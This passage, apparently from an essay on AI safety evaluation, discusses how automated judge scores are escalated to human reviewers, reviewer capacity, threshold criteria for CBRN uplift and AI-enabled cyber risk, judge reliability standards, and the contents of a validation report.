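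Two judges can also score every case, with a person reviewing the case when they disagree. The threshold for review should allow for ordinary noise. If each judge has an independent random error of 8 points, their scores will differ by more than 16 points about 16 per cent of the time, but by more than 30 points less than 1 per cent of the time. Even a large gap may not affect the decision. Scores of 80 and 98 are both critical, whereas 44 and 62 lead to different actions. A sensible rule would therefore escalate a case only when the gap is large and the scores fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

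Escalating cases on which judges disagree does not catch the errors they share. Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9 per cent of the cases on which they all agreed, and a rule based on disagreement would have sent none of these errors to a person. An organisation that uses this rule should also have people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

### Severe categories and hard limits

A single cut-off for all kinds of harm makes sense only if missing any of them would be equally serious. A company could set the cut-off for review at 2 per cent for ordinary harmful answers and 0.1 per cent for answers about nerve agents. It could also send any record with two or more harmful actions to a reviewer, whatever its overall score. This rule might have caught the chains of escalating harm that the judges placed at level 4, because the judges had recognised the worst single step.

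Escalation rules can produce many false alarms when severe answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is severe and a rule wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the reviewer will see about 100 harmless answers for each severe one. Ten such rules with independent errors would together flag nearly 10 per cent of harmless answers. Rules written for known dangers may also miss new ones.

Hard limits address a related problem, where good scores on minor points hide a serious failure. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative system for assessing patients before surgery. A language model acting as an anaesthetist lists the risks, other models acting as specialists make their own lists, and an automated judge compares the lists. The overall score is weighted 30 per cent on coverage of the specialists' risks, 30 on critical items,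 20 on correctness, and 10 each on priorities and recommended actions.

Suppose the anaesthetist model overlooks a patient's past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous years later. If the specialists' rules treat this as critical, the omission limits the critical-items score to 0.40. With perfect scores elsewhere, the total is

100 × (0.30 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 82

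Several major omissions would still leave a total of 76, which is within the "medium" band of 70 to 89. The system therefore caps the total at 69 when there is any major omission and sends the case to a person.

Clegg and colleagues point out that the cap fails if the specialist model misses the same item, because nothing then triggers it. The comparison may also fail if the two lists use different terms for the same thing, such as "arterial oxygen saturation" and "SpO₂". The system illustrates the mechanism, but they report no error rates to show how often it works.

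### What reviewers can handle

An escalation rule will not operate as written if it sends reviewers more cases than they can read. If the 10,000 answers in the example arrive every day and reviewers can read 400 a day, the backlog grows by 185 cases a day under cut-off A and by 1,183 under cut-off B.

When reviewers can check only 400 cases a day, lowering the cut-off can reduce the number of serious cases they find. If they pick the 400 at random from the day's queue, they find about 62 serious cases with cut-off A but only 25 with the lower cut-off, B, because B fills the queue with harmless cases. If they start with the highest scores instead, they review the same 400 cases with either cut-off, so the cut-off has no effect. Anthropic's weekly review of about 50 transcripts is probably also limited by reviewers' time.

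The company also needs a default for cases that no reviewer reaches. Holding an action until someone has reviewed it is safe but interrupts legitimate work. If actions proceed automatically after a day, cases at the end of the queue are recorded but not reviewed in time. The study of financial documents lists queueing delay, differences in reviewers' skill and errors introduced during review as factors its cost model may need to include.

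### Threshold exceedance criteria for weapons uplift

Three recent proposals apply ideas like these to AI safety thresholds, and the first has had by far the largest test. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set numerical criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They define *uplift* as the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what public tools such as a search engine provide.

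The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and used the model to revise it the next day. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which had involved the model. An extra expert joined the scoring when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a likelihood estimate.

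The core criterion requires the model to improve at least one measure by a statistically significant amount that is at least 10 per cent of that measure's range. This must hold both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. Further criteria cover the quality of the instructions and the estimated chance that a plan would succeed. A domain crosses the threshold only if it meets every criterion.

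Only the radiological domain did. Gupta and colleagues report that the developer then changed the model's training and content filters, and that the model was below the thresholds when retested. All four domains met the two criteria on the quality of instructions, so those criteria did not distinguish between them.

Because the uplift must be statistically significant, this is a rule-in standard, and like other such standards it favours a developer whose study is small or noisy. Under a rule-out standard, the study would have to exclude an improvement of 10 per cent. Requiring uplift in both comparisons also favours the developer. A model that greatly helped beginners to write new plans but did not improve existing ones would not cross the threshold, even though the researchers found that the two effects can go in opposite directions.

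Some verdicts depend on how the researchers combined expert opinions. For the chance of mass casualties from a biological attack, technical experts gave the plans an average of 2.6 per cent and experts in terrorist operations gave 19.6 per cent. The framework uses the lower figure, which is below the limit of 4 per cent, but the average of the two, 11 per cent, would have been above it. The overall result for biology would not have changed, because both groups' estimates for delivering a weapon were below the limit of 26 per cent.

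The limits come from small historical samples. The 4 per cent is based on four of 89 biological plots. The study counted plots that caused ten or more casualties because none had reached the 100 that its scenarios required. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 11 per cent. The researchers expect to recalibrate the thresholds as models improve, and acknowledge that nobody can test the plans by carrying them out.

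### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to yes-or-no capability cut-offs because these don't express how likely harm is. They propose *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects the probabilities of another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities throughout the network.

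Their illustration concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal information. They cite an experiment in which automated messages had a click-through rate of 54 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for traditional attacks. Suppose a network also assumes that 40 per cent of expert-quality messages get past an email filter, compared with 10 per cent of ordinary ones. If experts believe that a model writes expert-quality messages 30 per cent of the time, the probability that an employee clicks on a given message is

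0.30 × 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.073

An evaluator now tests the model, and eight of ten messages are of expert quality. The effect on the network depends on the weight given to the experts' opinion, which Jackson and colleagues suggest treating as a number of imaginary observations. If it counts as ten observations, the estimate of 30 per cent rises to (3 + 8)/20, or 55 per cent, and the probability of a click rises to 12.4 per cent. If it counts as 100, the estimate rises only to 35 per cent and the probability of a click to 8.2 per cent. The same test results would therefore push the probability of a click past a 10 per cent threshold with the first weight but not with the second.

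An outsider could at least see this assumption and challenge it, which is an advantage over an unexplained committee decision. A developer could also vary each node to find out which one matters most. But someone still has to set a cut-off by deciding what probability is intolerable, and the Berkeley researchers accept that this is a decision for society.

The proposal is at an early stage. The researchers built only "toy" networks, and they found no standard way to convert safety test results into the probabilities a network needs. They also warn that industry reports, an important source of data, may exaggerate threats that help sell security products.

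### Stricter reliability for high-risk cases

The third proposal, from the framework Tempest-Walters first posted in December 2025, would require an automated judge's labels to reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.61 with experts' labels before an organisation relies on them. In high-risk cases, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa would have to reach a higher threshold. The framework does not specify that threshold, so organisations would have to set it before collecting data.

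Using the lower end of the confidence interval requires evidence that the judge agrees with experts before it is relied on, so sample size matters a great deal. Suppose the judge's kappa is 0.75 and chance agreement is 50 per cent. By a standard approximation for unweighted kappa, the lower end would be 0.61 with about 86 expert-labelled cases and 0.70 with about 670. Few organisations have 670 expert-labelled examples of severe harm, so this rule would often leave high-risk cases with people, which seems right when evidence is lacking.

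A judge would also have to give stable scores on a second run and pass tests for specific biases, such as favouring longer answers. If it fails, the organisation revises the scoring instructions and tests it again. Each attempt should use new cases, so that the judge cannot pass just because the test was repeated.

So far Tempest-Walters has tried the procedure only on treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. A judge scored three plans per patient, each of them twice, which gave 57 pairs of scores. There was no expert panel for comparison. The two main scores were fairly stable. The risk level matched in 88 per cent of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.16.

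Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa to 52 of the 57 plans being in the high-risk group. This partly explains it, but the figures are also consistent with the judge rating only one plan below high risk in both runs. The results therefore don't show that the judge can reliably recognise a lower-risk case. This matters because the risk level determines which cases must meet the stricter standard.

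### Flexible bands and firm commitments

A review band lets a developer that would prefer not to act call an awkward result "borderline", order more tests and release the model while the tests continue. Jackson and colleagues similarly fear that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" will lead to "ever-shifting thresholds". An outsider can see when a company has crossed a plain cut-off, though such a cut-off may be crude.

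This objection is strong if the developer sets the band's limits and consequences after seeing the score, but much weaker if it publishes them beforehand. Gupta and colleagues fix their criteria before collecting data for the same reason, "to prevent post-hoc rationalization". Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 70, a review band from 57 to 83 and a 30-day deadline for the review. If the review has not shown by then that the model is below the threshold, the stronger safeguards apply. A model that scores 60 is therefore reviewed before it is classified, and the developer gains nothing by delaying the review.

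The default action determines whether the band is a real commitment. The band works as a higher cut-off with extra documentation if unresolved cases count as safe, and as a lower cut-off with a chance to appeal if they count as dangerous. Critics should therefore ask about the default before objecting to the band's width.

A company can drop a rule it set in advance, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, but it can also drop a single numerical cut-off. A developer can make changes to either harder to abuse by publishing the reasons for each change and applying the change only to models it has not yet tested.

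### What a validation report should contain

An organisation that relies on a score should publish enough for someone else to judge whether the score supports the decision. A useful report would include the following:

- **The decision.** The action that follows each category, the cut-offs and any band around them, who decides, and the default if nobody decides in time.
- **The judge.** The exact model version, instructions, scale and temperature, and the version of any policy it applies. Without these, nobody can tell whether a later change makes the results out of date.
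- **The cases.** How the evaluators selected them, the number in each category and near each cut-off, and the weights that relate the sample to real use.
- **The reference ratings.** The raters' qualifications, whether they worked independently and without seeing the judge's scores, and how well they agreed with one another.
- **Agreement.** A rank correlation, the offset and limits of agreement for each category, the full table of expert and judge labels, and a comparison with a fixed guess.
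- **Performance at the cut-off.** Sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that are correct, with their confidence intervals and the assumed base rate.
- **Calibration.** The fit near the cut-off, measured on the unit that people act on. The study of financial documents warns that calibrated probabilities for fragments of text do not guarantee a calibrated probability for the whole document.
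- **Stability.** The share of cases that change category on a second run, with another judge, and in each language the system serves.
- **Costs and capacity.** The assumed cost of a miss, the ratio at which another cut-off would be better, the expected number of reviews a day and the number that staff can complete.
- **Unreviewed cases.** Expert ratings for a random sample of cases that the rule did not escalate.
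- **Failures and expiry.** Every earlier attempt at validation, including the ones the judge failed, and the events that will require a new one, such as a model update, a change of policy or a new group of users.
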